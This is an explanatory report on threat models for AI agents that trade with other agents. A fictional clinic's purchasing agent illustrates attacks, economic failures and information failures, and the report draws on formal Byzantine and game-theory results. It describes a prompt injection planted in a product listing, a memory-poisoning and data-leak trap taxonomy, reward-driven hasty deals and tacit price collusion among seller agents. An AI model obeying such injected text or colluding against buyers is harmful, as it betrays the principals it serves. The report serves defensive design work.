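# Threat models for AI agents among other agents: attacks, economic failures and bad information

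## What a threat model is and what can go wrong among agents

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about what can go wrong in a system, who or what could cause it, what they can do, and what needs protecting. The term comes from computer security, where engineers write the threat model before choosing defences because each defence works only against certain dangers. For example, a strong password doesn't stop a dishonest employee who already has it. AI agents now buy goods, negotiate contracts and share work for people and companies, and they sometimes deal with other agents. They can fail because someone attacks them, because incentives lead to a bad result, or because they rely on poor information. Designers disagree about which of these to plan for first, and the choice shapes much of the rest of a design.

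An AI agent is a program that works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's government, breaks the loop into three steps. A large language model plans how to make progress on a task, the software around it carries out an action using the agent's tools, and the model observes the outcome and plans again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent by this definition. The loop lets an agent abandon an approach that isn't working, but it also lets the agent take many actions, such as placing a dozen orders, before anyone checks them.

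An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A counterparty is another agent, person or firm that the agent deals with and that serves a different principal. When a clinic's agent buys gloves from a wholesaler's agent, the clinic is the buying agent's principal and the wholesaler's agent is its counterparty. For the wholesaler's agent, the principal is the wholesaler and the counterparty is the clinic's agent.

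### A clinic and twenty sellers

Suppose a small clinic hands its ordering to a purchasing agent. Each month the agent needs 1,000 boxes of examination gloves, and twenty seller agents, each working for a different wholesaler, offer them. Supplying a box costs any of the wholesalers $8, counting an ordinary profit, so $8 is the price that full competition would produce. (The clinic and its numbers are fictional.)

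A threat model for this agent answers four questions.

- **What needs protecting?** The clinic's money, certainly, and a supply of gloves that don't tear. Probably also its price ceiling, since a seller who learns that the clinic would pay $11 has little reason to offer $8.
- **Who or what causes the harm?** A dishonest wholesaler might. So might the clinic's own agent, or all twenty sellers together without any of them breaking a rule, or nobody in particular.
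- **What can they do?** A wholesaler can write anything it likes in its listing, change its price by the minute and perhaps open extra accounts. The clinic might assume that no wholesaler can get into its bank account.
- **What do they know?** A seller who knows which language model runs the clinic's agent can rehearse a trick on its own copy until the trick works. Without that knowledge the seller has to guess.

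The answers are assumptions, and the clinic can get them wrong. Suppose it assumes that twenty accounts belong to twenty different wholesalers. If one wholesaler runs nine of them, an agent that compares all twenty offers is comparing only twelve sellers.

Now let the clinic lose money for four months running.

In January one wholesaler adds a line to its product description saying that purchasing software should treat this supplier as pre-approved and skip the price comparison. The clinic's agent, which has to read descriptions to do its job, takes the line for an instruction from the clinic and orders all 1,000 boxes at $11 each, spending $3,000 more than it needed to. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It is one form of **adversarial manipulation**, deliberate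 action by an outsider to make an agent act against its principal's interest.

In February the clinic's agent loses another $1,000, although nobody attacks it. The company that built the agent had rewarded it in training for closing deals quickly, so it accepts the first tolerable offer, $9, when one more round of bargaining would have brought $8. This is **incentive misalignment**: an agent pursues something other than what its principal wants because of how someone trained, instructed or rewarded it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the problem to the incomplete contracts that economists have long studied. Just as no employment contract can list everything an employer cares about, no reward can list everything a clinic cares about, so the designer leaves gaps. Such agents still optimise, but, as Hadfield and Koh write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

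By March the developer has corrected the reward. The agent bargains hard, compares all twenty offers and takes the cheapest, at $9.50. Each seller agent has been watching the other nineteen sellers' prices, and when one raises its price the rest follow, because undercutting would only start a round of cuts that leaves every seller worse off. No wholesaler asked for this, and the seller agents exchanged no messages. At $9.50, the clinic makes do with 900 boxes. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory and field studies in which independent pricing algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level.

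That is a **market failure**, in which agents each serve their own principals but the collective result is worse than one that was available. The clinic overpays by $1,350 on the 900 boxes, but this is a transfer to the wholesalers. The joint loss comes from the 100 boxes that the clinic would have bought at $8 and went without. If their value to the clinic was spread evenly between $8 and $9.50 each, that loss is only about $75. A clinic manager will therefore consider this failure much more serious than an economist adding up everyone's welfare will. Incentive misalignment and market failure together make up **economic failure**, which is harm that arises from incentives.

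In April the price is back at $8 and the agent picks the best-rated gloves. A fifth of them tear, so the clinic has to buy 1,250 boxes to get 1,000 boxes' worth of usable gloves, which costs an extra $2,000. The ratings were misleading, though no one had lied. Other buyers' agents had posted them on delivery, before any nurse put a glove on, and later agents had copied them. This is an **information failure**, in which agents decide badly because what they can observe is false, missing, unverifiable or copied from one another.

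### Sorting failures by their remedy

The four categories overlap. Suppose the wholesaler of the tearing gloves had opened 300 accounts and written the good reviews itself. The immediate cause of the clinic's $2,000 loss would still be a rating that doesn't track quality, but an outsider would have caused the loss on purpose, so the fake reviews would be both an attack and an information failure. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' plain summary of the Gradient Institute study, describes a similar case in which a malicious agent registers several identities that vouch for one another until a reputation system rates them as trustworthy. This is a Sybil attack, in which one actor operates many identities that appear independent.

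Misalignment can also produce bad information by distorting prices. Hadfield and Koh note that agents' buying mistakes don't affect market prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The mistakes would not be independent if thousands of clinics used the same agent. If that agent had a slight bias towards whichever seller appears at the top of the page, all the clinics would err in the same direction, and the top seller could charge more for gloves that are no better. Price would then no longer be a guide to quality, even for a clinic that does its own shopping. A failure is correlated when many agents fail in the same way at the same time because they share a model, a source or a rule.

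Since causes overlap like this, a designer learns more by asking whether the harm would stop if the attacker disappeared, if someone's incentives changed, or if the agent had better information.

| The clinic's loss | Remove the attacker | Change incentives | Supply better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile line in a listing | Loss stops | Helps if a penalty deters the seller | Helps if the agent can tell the clinic's instructions from a seller's text |
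| Reward for fast deals | No attacker | Loss stops once the reward counts the price paid | Little effect: the agent had no reason to look for a better offer |
| Prices settled at $9.50 | No attacker | Loss stops if undercutting pays again | May backfire: sellers match prices because they can see them |
| Copied ratings | No attacker | Helps if reviewers gain by testing the gloves | Loss stops |
| Fake reviews | Loss stops | Helps if faking costs more than it earns | Loss stops once the agent sees independent test results |

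The fast-deal reward and the $9.50 price each have one remedy that works. Fake reviews have several, so a designer can use the test to identify possible remedies for them, but not to give them a single label.

To tell the two kinds of economic failure apart, we also need to ask whose incentives have to change. If the clinic's agent did exactly what the clinic wants, the loss from the fast-deal reward would disappear, so that loss came from misalignment. But a loyal agent would still pay $9.50 in March. Fixing that requires changing the mechanism, the set of rules (such as an auction, a contract or a reputation system) that determines what follows from agents' actions.

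This test gives a definite answer only once it is clear who is designing the system and what they control. Attackers respond to incentives too, so every attack would count as an incentive problem if we could assume a large enough fine. The test should therefore consider only fines that the designer can levy. The clinic can't fine a wholesaler, so it has to treat a hostile listing as an attack that its agent must resist. For a marketplace operator that holds a deposit from each wholesaler, the same listing is partly a matter of incentives, because the operator can take a fine from the deposit. Researchers have proposed other taxonomies, but this one has the advantage of helping designers decide what to do.

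### Three settings and who controls what

What a designer controls depends heavily on where the agent operates. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. The clinic might run its own ordering, stock-keeping and payments agents. It can read every log, rewrite any instruction and switch off any agent, and it trusts the agents because it knows where they came from. Full control does not prevent failure, even when nobody attacks and no interests clash. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a pure information failure in a public experiment where several agents shared a file system. One agent hallucinated a contact list, and a second created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The rest took the file as proof that the list had existed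 and become corrupted, and the whole group turned to recovering it, although humans repeatedly told them that there had never been a list.

*Federated governance* means that several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, which they negotiate among themselves or a mediating party sets. The department compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes through two national regulators and two air traffic control systems and is routine because a common framework covers both. For the clinic, the shared environment would be a medical-supplies marketplace that checks identities, keeps shared records and settles disputes. The clinic still controls its own agent, but it cannot inspect a wholesaler's agent to find out why the price is $9.50. It has to ask the marketplace operator, who can compare the records of all twenty sellers. Trust between the members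 now depends on the operator, and the new risks come from the other organisations, whose interests diverge and whose agents are opaque.

*Open environments* have no central authority. The clinic's agent finds wholesalers on the public internet, where no one vouches for them, so it should distrust them by default. Reid and colleagues see two ways for an organisation to operate there. It can give its agent few tools and narrow goals, which makes the agent less useful. Or it can keep the agent capable and have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, an arrangement they call polycentric governance. The second option needs identity registers and reputation systems, which few places have yet built.

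From one setting to the next, the clinic loses more control over some risks than others. It can correct a bad reward in all three settings because it owns the agent. It can also make its agent more resistant to hostile listings in any setting, but only an operator can expel the seller. The clinic cannot correct the $9.50 price once the sellers belong to someone else, and in the open setting there may be no one in a position to notice it. Risks also accumulate, so an agent in an open environment can still suffer everything that goes wrong inside a single organisation. Reid and colleagues stress that an organisation enters a setting by deciding to deploy there, not by using a more capable model.

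### How far agents already trade

Agents still make a very small share of retail purchases, but the number is growing fast. They accounted for less than 1% of transactions on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites a New York Times report that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders over those days. That is about one dollar for every 2,000 of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe recorded over the same period a year earlier. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91% yearly rise in AI traffic to American retail sites, but this figure counts visits rather than purchases. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that orders placed by agents reached 197 times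 the level of the previous peak season across the merchants it serves, presumably from a tiny base.

Forter's data also suggest that retail agents have drifted towards the open setting. In early September, 15% of agent orders went through stores' ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in forms as a shopper would. The rest used commerce protocols, under which the store gives the agent direct access to its checkout. By late November, after Meta had launched its Muse agent, the share going through ordinary pages was 80%. Retailers are responding individually. Amazon barred Muse over security and privacy concerns (PYMNTS, *Amazon Bars Meta’s Muse AI Agent From eCommerce Marketplace*, 2026), while Walmart let it in through its own gateway (PYMNTS, *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday*, 2026).

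Business purchasing, which is closer to the clinic's case, involves larger sums. The software-purchasing company Vertice (2026) says that its negotiation agent has handled $500 million of spending in more than 4,000 negotiations, or about $125,000 each. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, says that large companies used not to haggle over purchases below $50,000 because they lacked the staff, and that even a mediocre negotiating agent is better than not negotiating. According to Keil, as reported by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, a person at first approves each round of bargaining, and customers later let the agent settle purchases of tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars alone. But when Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found that systems in which many agents coordinate by design were rare outside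 software development.

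## Formal models of malicious, selfish and faulty agents

The clinic's four bad months had different causes, and a designer who wants to guard against any of them can draw on two research traditions for ways to check a design. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together, analyze what happens when some of the machines break or turn hostile, while game theorists analyze what happens when every participant acts in its own interest. Both groups call a good design robust, but they mean different things by it, and engineers use the word in at least two other senses.

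### Four meanings of robustness

Suppose the clinic can choose between two buying policies. Under the open policy, its agent reads all twenty listings and takes the cheapest offer, paying $8 a box in a normal month and $11 when a hostile listing fools it. Under the vetted policy, the agent buys only from three wholesalers that the clinic has checked, which charge $9 a box. On 1,000 boxes, the clinic overpays by $3,000 under the open policy if its agent is fooled and by nothing otherwise, while under the vetted policy it always overpays by $1,000.

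*Worst-case robustness* means choosing the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{a \in A}\ L(\pi, a)$$

Here π is a policy, A is the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and L is the loss. The clinic would pick the vetted policy, because $1,000 is less than $3,000. This calculation does not include how often attacks happen or any attack missing from A, such as a vetted wholesaler that turns dishonest.

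*Distributional robustness* means performing well across the range of counterparties that the agent will probably meet. The simplest version minimises the average loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p \sim D}\,[L(\pi, p)]$$

where p is a population of counterparties and D says how likely each population is. If hostile listings fool the agent one month in ten, the open policy loses $300 a month on average and beats the vetted one. It stops winning once they succeed more than one month in three. The weak point is D, because attackers react. If wholesalers learn that many clinics use the open policy, more of them will plant hostile lines, and the estimate of one month in ten will be out of date. (Whether to minimise average or worst-case loss is a dispute of its own.)

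*Strategic robustness* means that no agent gains by departing from the rules while the others keep to them. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium:

$$u_i(\sigma) \ \ge\ u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \sigma_i'$$

where σ lists everyone's strategies, u is an agent's payoff, and the subscript −i stands for everyone except agent i. Honest listings are not an equilibrium under the open policy, since a wholesaler can gain $3,000 by adding one line. If a marketplace operator catches half of such lines and keeps the wholesaler's deposit each time, a deposit above $6,000 removes the temptation. But the condition covers only one agent deviating at a time, and only agents that care about their deposits. It also puts no limit on how much a deviation hurts everybody else.

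*Resilience* in the engineer's sense means recovering after damage. It has no standard formula, though a natural measure is the extra loss added up from the moment of damage until things return to normal. A clinic that can cancel an order within a day gets back most of its $3,000 and scores well. The measure is little use for harm that nobody can undo, such as a price ceiling that has leaked to twenty sellers. (Confusingly, game theorists use "k-resilient" for a strategic property, which appears below.)

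### Why tolerating malice is not enough

A Byzantine agent is one that may behave in any way, whether from malice or a fault. Computer scientists have designed many protocols (rules for exchanging messages) that provably work when up to f of n computers are Byzantine. The proofs assume that all the other computers follow the protocol, which is reasonable when one company owns all the machines.

It is much less reasonable when every machine belongs to somebody else. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, point out that any owner may then alter the software to save effort. Since all of them might do so, counting selfish machines as Byzantine doesn't work either: no limit on the number of faults would hold. Their BAR model therefore has three classes of computer, or node:

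- Byzantine nodes deviate arbitrarily, for any reason.
- Altruistic nodes follow the protocol even when it costs them.
- Rational nodes are self-interested agents. They deviate if and only if it raises their net benefit, which the designer can calculate.

A protocol that withstands malicious nodes can still fail among rational, self-interested ones. *BAR Games* (Clement, Napper and colleagues, 2006) explains that honest nodes have to do extra work to make up for Byzantine nodes' misdeeds, and selfish nodes are unlikely to volunteer for it.

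This can happen in a backup service whose members store one another's files. The members agree on each action by having one member propose it and the others pass on signed copies of the proposal. Because the proposer may have crashed, the protocol also lets a member send a short message saying that it timed out waiting. Nobody can prove that a member who sends this message actually received the proposal, so a selfish member will prefer the short message, which uses less bandwidth. If enough members do this, the service stalls, even though none of them is malicious. The proof of Byzantine tolerance contains no mistake, but it assumes that members who are neither faulty nor malicious follow the protocol.

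Aiyer and colleagues fix this by making the timeout message as long as the longest possible proposal, so that lying saves nothing. Members also refuse to deal with anyone who owes them a message, and a member that is late has to do extra work. If a proposer is slow, the others want to finish its round and get to their own turns, while the proposer wants to hold out for its own proposal. The protocol therefore excludes the proposer from the steps that close the round, which requires an extra node. It needs 3f + 2 nodes to tolerate f Byzantine ones, while standard protocols of this kind need 3f + 1. The prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten nodes in under four minutes, and the data would survive the failure of three of them.

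The guarantee depends on many assumptions. A trusted authority decides who may join, and extra identities are hard to get. Rational nodes value the service far more than the resources they put into it, expect the worst from Byzantine nodes, and don't collude; any that do collude count as Byzantine. Aiyer and colleagues had in mind groups such as 30 co-workers or 500 students in a dormitory, so their setting is closer to a marketplace that checks its members than to the open internet.

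Selfish failures can also look much like attacks. *Rationality-proof consensus* (Martin and Jung, 2018) describes one in blockchains, which are shared ledgers whose members earn rewards for adding blocks of transactions. In many blockchains, a newcomer must post a deposit before it can add blocks, and the deposit is itself a transaction that an existing member has to include. Every newcomer reduces the existing members' expected rewards, so each member does better by leaving the deposit out. Martin and Jung propose taking away a member's reward if at least f + 1 others report it for this. Since at most f members are Byzantine, they can't get anybody punished on their own.

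### Coalitions and bystanders

Treating colluders as Byzantine is convenient but crude, because colluders usually have goals that a designer can plan around. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) counts colluders separately from Byzantine agents. Its definition has two parts, and *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) illustrates each part with a small game.

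In one game every player picks 0 or 1. If everyone picks 0, everyone gets 1. If exactly two players pick 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. In all other cases everyone gets nothing. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches alone ends up with nothing, but any pair can double its payoff by switching together. A strategy profile is *k-resilient* if no coalition C of up to k players can make any of its members better off:

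$$u_i(\sigma) \ \ge\ u_i(\tau_C, \sigma_{-C}) \quad \text{for all } i \in C,\ |C| \le k$$

where τ stands for whatever the coalition does instead. Everyone picking 0 is therefore 1-resilient but not 2-resilient. The condition is strict, because a deviation that helps just one member is enough to break it. Abraham and colleagues wanted this so as to cover a player who has hijacked other machines and uses them for its own benefit.

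In the other game, n agents sit at a bargaining table. If they all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 and those who stay get nothing. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, so staying is k-resilient for every k. But if a single agent crashes, everyone still at the table loses everything. What is missing is *t-immunity*, which requires that no set T of up to t players can hurt the others, whatever it does:

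$$u_i(\tau_T, \sigma_{-T}) \ \ge\ u_i(\sigma) \quad \text{for all } i \notin T,\ |T| \le t$$

The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* defines a *(k,t)-robust* equilibrium as a strategy profile that is t-immune and stays k-resilient no matter what the t arbitrary players do. A Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1, t = 0.

The t players need not be malicious. Abraham and colleagues describe them as players whose payoffs the designer doesn't know, and their example is a group of generous people on the file-sharing network Gnutella. Self-interested users had no obvious reason to share anything there, and almost 70% of users shared nothing, but the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

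Halpern notes that an equilibrium this robust doesn't exist in general for values other than k = 1, t = 0. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) uses a graded version, (t,r)-immunity, under which honest players may lose up to a limit r. This suits commerce better, since a clinic can tolerate a bad supplier that costs it $50 a month.

These equilibria are easier to find with a mediator, a trusted party that collects everyone's private information and tells each player what to do. A marketplace operator could play this part. Could the agents manage without one, just by exchanging messages? Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, work out when they can:

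- With n > 3(k + t) they can always replace the mediator, even without knowing one another's payoffs.
- With n at or below 3(k + t) there are games in which they can't, unless they know one another's payoffs and have a way to punish deviators, or have extra tools such as cryptography.
- With n > k + t they can come as close as they like to replacing it, provided they have cryptography and a public register linking each agent to its signing key.

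The clinic and its twenty seller accounts make 21 agents, so without extra tools they can tolerate six agents that collude or behave arbitrarily. If one wholesaler secretly runs nine of the accounts, that is too many, but with the key register they can tolerate all nine. The limit is tighter if messages can arrive with unpredictable delays, as they do on most of the internet. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) restates a 2019 result by Abraham, Dolev, Geffner and Halpern that needs n > 4(k + t) in this case, so the 21 agents could tolerate only five.

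### The price of anarchy and the price of malice

Robustness as defined so far is mostly a yes-or-no matter. Two ratios measure how much selfishness and malice cost. The *price of anarchy* is the social cost of the worst equilibrium among self-interested agents, divided by the lowest achievable social cost. The *price of malice*, which Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, introduced, compares the worst equilibrium when b players are malicious with the worst equilibrium when none are:

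$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\text{worst selfish equilibrium}}{\text{social optimum}} \qquad \text{PoM}(b) = \frac{\text{PoA with } b \text{ malicious players}}{\text{PoA with none}}$$

The costs that malicious players bear themselves don't count. Otherwise they could ruin the score just by hurting themselves.

A system can have a low price of anarchy and a high price of malice, or the reverse. Taxes or payments can reduce a high price of anarchy, but they do little about a high price of malice because malicious players don't respond to incentives. Often the only options are to defend the system against these players or keep their number small.

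Moscibroda and colleagues work this out for a game about computer viruses. The following version uses small numbers, chosen so that the sums can be checked by hand. An office has 110 computers arranged in 10 columns of 11, and each is connected to its neighbours above, below, left and right. Each owner either installs protection for $1 or takes a chance. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads through all the unprotected computers connected to it, and an infected owner loses $10. An unprotected owner in a connected cluster of k computers therefore expects to lose

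$$10 \times \frac{k}{110} = \frac{k}{11} \text{ dollars.}$$

When all owners are selfish, an owner installs protection if its cluster would otherwise exceed 11 computers, because the expected loss exceeds the $1 price of protection only in clusters larger than 11. Suppose that every second column is protected. Each unprotected column is a cluster of exactly 11, so each of its owners expects to lose $1 and has no reason to change. Protected owners have no reason to change either, since dropping protection would put them in a cluster of at least 12. This is an equilibrium, and it costs 55 × $1 for protection plus 55 × $1 in expected losses, or $110. No equilibrium costs more, because no owner accepts an expected loss above $1 when protection costs $1.

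A planner could protect the computers in a chessboard pattern. That also takes 55 installations, but each unprotected computer is isolated and has an expected loss of only $1/11. The total expected cost is $60. Selfishness therefore costs the office at least $50, and the price of anarchy is at least 110/60, or about 1.8.

In the earlier example of protected columns, if one computer in the second column claims to have protection but doesn't, it joins the unprotected columns on either side of it into a cluster of 23. The total expected loss of the 22 honest owners in that cluster rises from $22 to $46, or 23/11 dollars each. The 33 other unprotected owners expect to lose $1 each and the 54 protected owners pay $1 each, which brings the total for honest owners to $133. More liars in further columns join more clusters together, and the extra cost grows roughly with the square of the number of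 liars.

*Known liars.* Finally, suppose that the owners know how many liars there are but not where they are, and that each owner prepares for the worst possible placement. With one liar, an unprotected column of 11 is too risky, because the liar might connect it to another column. So the owner in the middle of each such column also installs protection, which splits the column into two clusters of five. Even if the liar joins two of these clusters, they form a cluster of only 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 computers, so the remaining owners are content to stay unprotected. The total cost is now about $87 when the liar is in the worst possible place.

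| Liars | Cost if owners don't know about them | Cost if owners know and prepare for the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $110 | $110 |
| 1 | $133 | $87 |
| 2 | $180 | $82 |
| 3 | $251 | $81 |

So the office does better with one known liar than with none. The selfish owners had installed too little protection, or put it in the wrong places, because each ignored the benefit to its neighbours. Fear of the liar partly corrects this, and Moscibroda and colleagues call the gain the Fear Factor.

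This result supports only limited conclusions. The game has many equilibria, and the table covers one family of them, so others could save less. Moscibroda and colleagues say only that malice can "potentially" help, and prove that the improvement can never exceed a factor of 48/√π, or about 27. The gain also depends on the owners being extremely cautious. Moscibroda and colleagues expect that owners who knew roughly where the liars were would cooperate less, which would shrink the gain. The table also assumes that the liars never change their claims. Two liars who keep switching between claiming protection and admitting they have none can stop the owners from ever settling, on any network, and neither price measures this failure of recovery.

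### Two roads and three buyers

Two simpler examples show how far apart the prices can be. The economist Arthur Pigou's network has two roads between two towns. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the fraction of drivers who use it. Since the narrow road is never slower than the wide one, every selfish driver takes it, and everyone needs 60 minutes. If half the drivers took each road, half would need 60 minutes and half 30, for an average of 45. The price of anarchy is therefore 60/45 = 4/3.

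If a fifth of the drivers are malicious and want to slow the others down, they can't do any more harm than selfish drivers do, because the narrow road is already full and the trip cannot take longer than 60 minutes. The price of malice is therefore 1.

Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan (2009), in *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games*, prove a more general result for networks with any number of parallel roads, each with a delay that rises linearly with traffic. A planner routes most of the traffic to minimise its total delay, and a malicious player routes the remaining share α to maximise that same delay. One of the malicious player's best strategies is to send its traffic wherever selfish drivers would go. This is because malicious traffic does the most harm on roads where the planner has many cars and each added car causes a large delay. The planner wants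 to use the roads that are still fast after the selfish traffic has chosen, and those are the roads the selfish traffic picked. On Pigou's roads with α = 20%, the planner's drivers average 48 minutes instead of 45, whether the other fifth are malicious or selfish. In general, the increase is at most a factor of 1 + α/2, and never more than 4/3.

The theorem needs both of its conditions. If the network also has a path that runs through every one of the parallel roads, a malicious player can send all its traffic down that path and cause harm in proportion to the number of roads. Delays that curve upwards also break the proof. This is a serious limitation for agents sharing a computing service, where queues tend to grow slowly at first and then very fast as the service fills up. In more general networks, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2007), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*,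 found cases where malicious traffic leaves the remaining selfish drivers better off, which they call a windfall of malice. Having a mediator advise the drivers would not produce that benefit without the malice, because *Fear in Mediation* proves that no mediator can improve on the best equilibrium in those games.

The other example reverses Pigou's result. Three clinics, A, B and C, want to place a joint order to get a bulk discount. A's agent decides whether to buy or wait and tells the other two agents, who then tell each other what they heard. All honest agents must do the same thing, and if A's agent is honest, they must do what it said. Selfishness does no harm here, because every honest agent wants agreement and so none gains by departing from the plan.

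One liar is enough to defeat it, as lecture slides from Imperial College London argue using two cases. Suppose B hears "buy" from A, but C tells B that A said "wait".

- If C is lying, A is honest and B must buy.
- If A is lying, it told B one thing and C another, and B must do whatever C does.

B sees the same messages in both cases. It has to buy because C might be the liar. But if A is the liar, then C is honest and has heard "wait" from A and "buy" from B, so by the same reasoning C waits. The joint order then fails because B buys while C waits.

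Adding a fourth clinic solves the problem. Each agent that receives A's decision takes the majority of what it heard from A and from the other two recipients. If A is honest, a single liar is outvoted. If A is the liar, the other three are honest, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same answer. Lamport, Shostak and Pease prove in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that with unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the parties are loyal, so n parties can tolerate f disloyal ones only if n is at least 3f + 1. Signatures change this, because C cannot produce a signed "wait" that A never sent. If A signs conflicting messages, B and C can show them to each other and fall back on a default they agreed on beforehand.

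An operator who looked only at the price of anarchy would fix Pigou's roads first and consider the joint order safe.

### How well the models fit language-model agents

None of these models had language-model agents in mind, and some of their assumptions fit such agents badly.

To use incentives on the rational class, a designer has to know what agents are trying to achieve, and Hadfield and Koh say nobody can be sure of that. Martin and Jung explain that the protocol still tolerates an agent whose payoffs differ from what the designer assumed, but that the agent counts against the Byzantine limit. This works for a few unusual agents, but if a popular purchasing agent has learned to close deals quickly, half the market may count as Byzantine. Aiyer and colleagues also assume that a node follows the protocol when it gains nothing by deviating, since deviating takes effort. That assumption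 is weaker than it was in 2005 if an agent can rewrite its own software in a few minutes. However, many language-model agents follow instructions without working out whether they benefit, so they look more like the altruistic class, at least until their principals instruct them otherwise.

The Byzantine class includes agents that make mistakes, because a Byzantine agent may do anything. A guarantee against f Byzantine agents therefore also holds against f agents that hallucinate. But this is an inefficient way to handle an agent that misreads one invoice in fifty and is otherwise fine, because the worst-case proof assumes that the agent makes the most damaging error at the most damaging moment. Graded immunity is a better match if the designer can quantify the loss from an ordinary mistake.

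Some formal models allow for an honest agent that turns hostile, for example after reading a message, though the BAR model seems to rule this out because it sorts nodes into fixed classes. *Computer Science and Game Theory* describes an adversary that can corrupt an agent in the middle of play, changing it from non-faulty to faulty. Abraham and colleagues similarly restate t-immunity as a game in which nature picks up to t players and changes their preferences. These models can represent a hijacked purchasing agent quite well, but it is hard to set a limit on t. In a dormitory, corrupting another machine takes some work, so plausibly only a few will be corrupted. But an attacker who has found a sentence that works on one purchasing agent can send it to twenty with almost no extra effort.

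Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so they are more likely to fail together. Suppose ten agents run an agreement protocol that tolerates three faults, and each agent fails on 5% of tasks. If the failures are independent, four or more agents fail together on about one task in 1,000. If all ten are copies of one model and fail on exactly the same tasks, the protocol fails on one task in 20, which is no better than using a single agent. The rate for real copies will be somewhere in between, since they read different prompts and their outputs vary.

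The bound n ≥ 3f + 1 still holds in all these cases, but the designer has to choose f carefully because agents that run on the same model can fail together. Twenty agents can tolerate six faults, so they can survive the complete failure of any one model if they are split evenly across four models, but not the failure of a model that runs twelve of them.

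## Attacks through hostile content, fake identities and spread between agents

In the formal models, an agent is either hostile from the start or becomes hostile by chance. A language-model agent can become hostile because it read a web page. Whoever wrote the page needs no password or access to the agent's software.

### Why agents mistake data for instructions

A language model receives everything as one long sequence of text. For the clinic's purchasing agent, the sequence might start with the developer's rules, go on to the clinic's order for 1,000 boxes of gloves, and end with twenty product descriptions that the wholesalers wrote. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to obey some parts and merely read others. But models only learn this as a habit, and unusual wording can make it fail. They have no built-in barrier between commands and other text, as older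 software often does. When a web shop looks up a customer's name, for example, it can send the database the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command.

An agent has to work out which instructions in outside text the clinic would want it to follow. It can't ignore them all, because some are ordinary conditions of sale. A listing may say that the minimum order is 50 boxes, or that buyers must choose a delivery slot before they pay, and an agent that ignored such lines couldn't complete the purchase. The agent has to judge each instruction by what the text means, so an attacker can try to word a malicious instruction to look like one of these conditions.

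### Six parts of an agent to attack

At Google DeepMind, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps* (2026), sorted hostile content by the part of the agent that it targets.

| Class of trap | Target | How it works | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions sit where software reads them but people don't look, such as a page's code or an image's pixels | On 280 web pages, hidden instructions changed 15–29% of summaries, depending on the model |
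| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Loaded or authoritative wording tilts a judgement without giving a command | Shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False records enter a store that the agent consults later | One attack on memory worked more than 80% of the time and left other behaviour mostly unchanged |
| Behavioural control | Actions | Commands make the agent send out private data or start helper agents that serve the attacker | Attacks that made five web agents leak files and passwords worked more than 80% of the time |
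| Systemic | Many agents at once | A false signal or a crowd of fake agents exploits the way agents react to one another | Fake agents pushed a group of real ones towards a wrong consensus |
| Human-in-the-loop | The supervisor | The agent's output tires or misleads the person who approves its work | Hidden text made summarising tools present ransomware commands as repair steps |

An attacker can combine these attacks. Hidden text in a January listing might make the clinic's agent record in its memory that the wholesaler has passed a safety audit. That record would bias every later order toward the wholesaler, even after the wholesaler removed the text.

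The evidence is much thinner for the last two classes, systemic and human-in-the-loop traps, which *AI Agent Traps* describes as more theoretical. Franklin has written on social media that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, but the paper's more cautious wording seems the better guide. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had released code, data or attack prompts. Most of those experiments involved attacks on a single agent.

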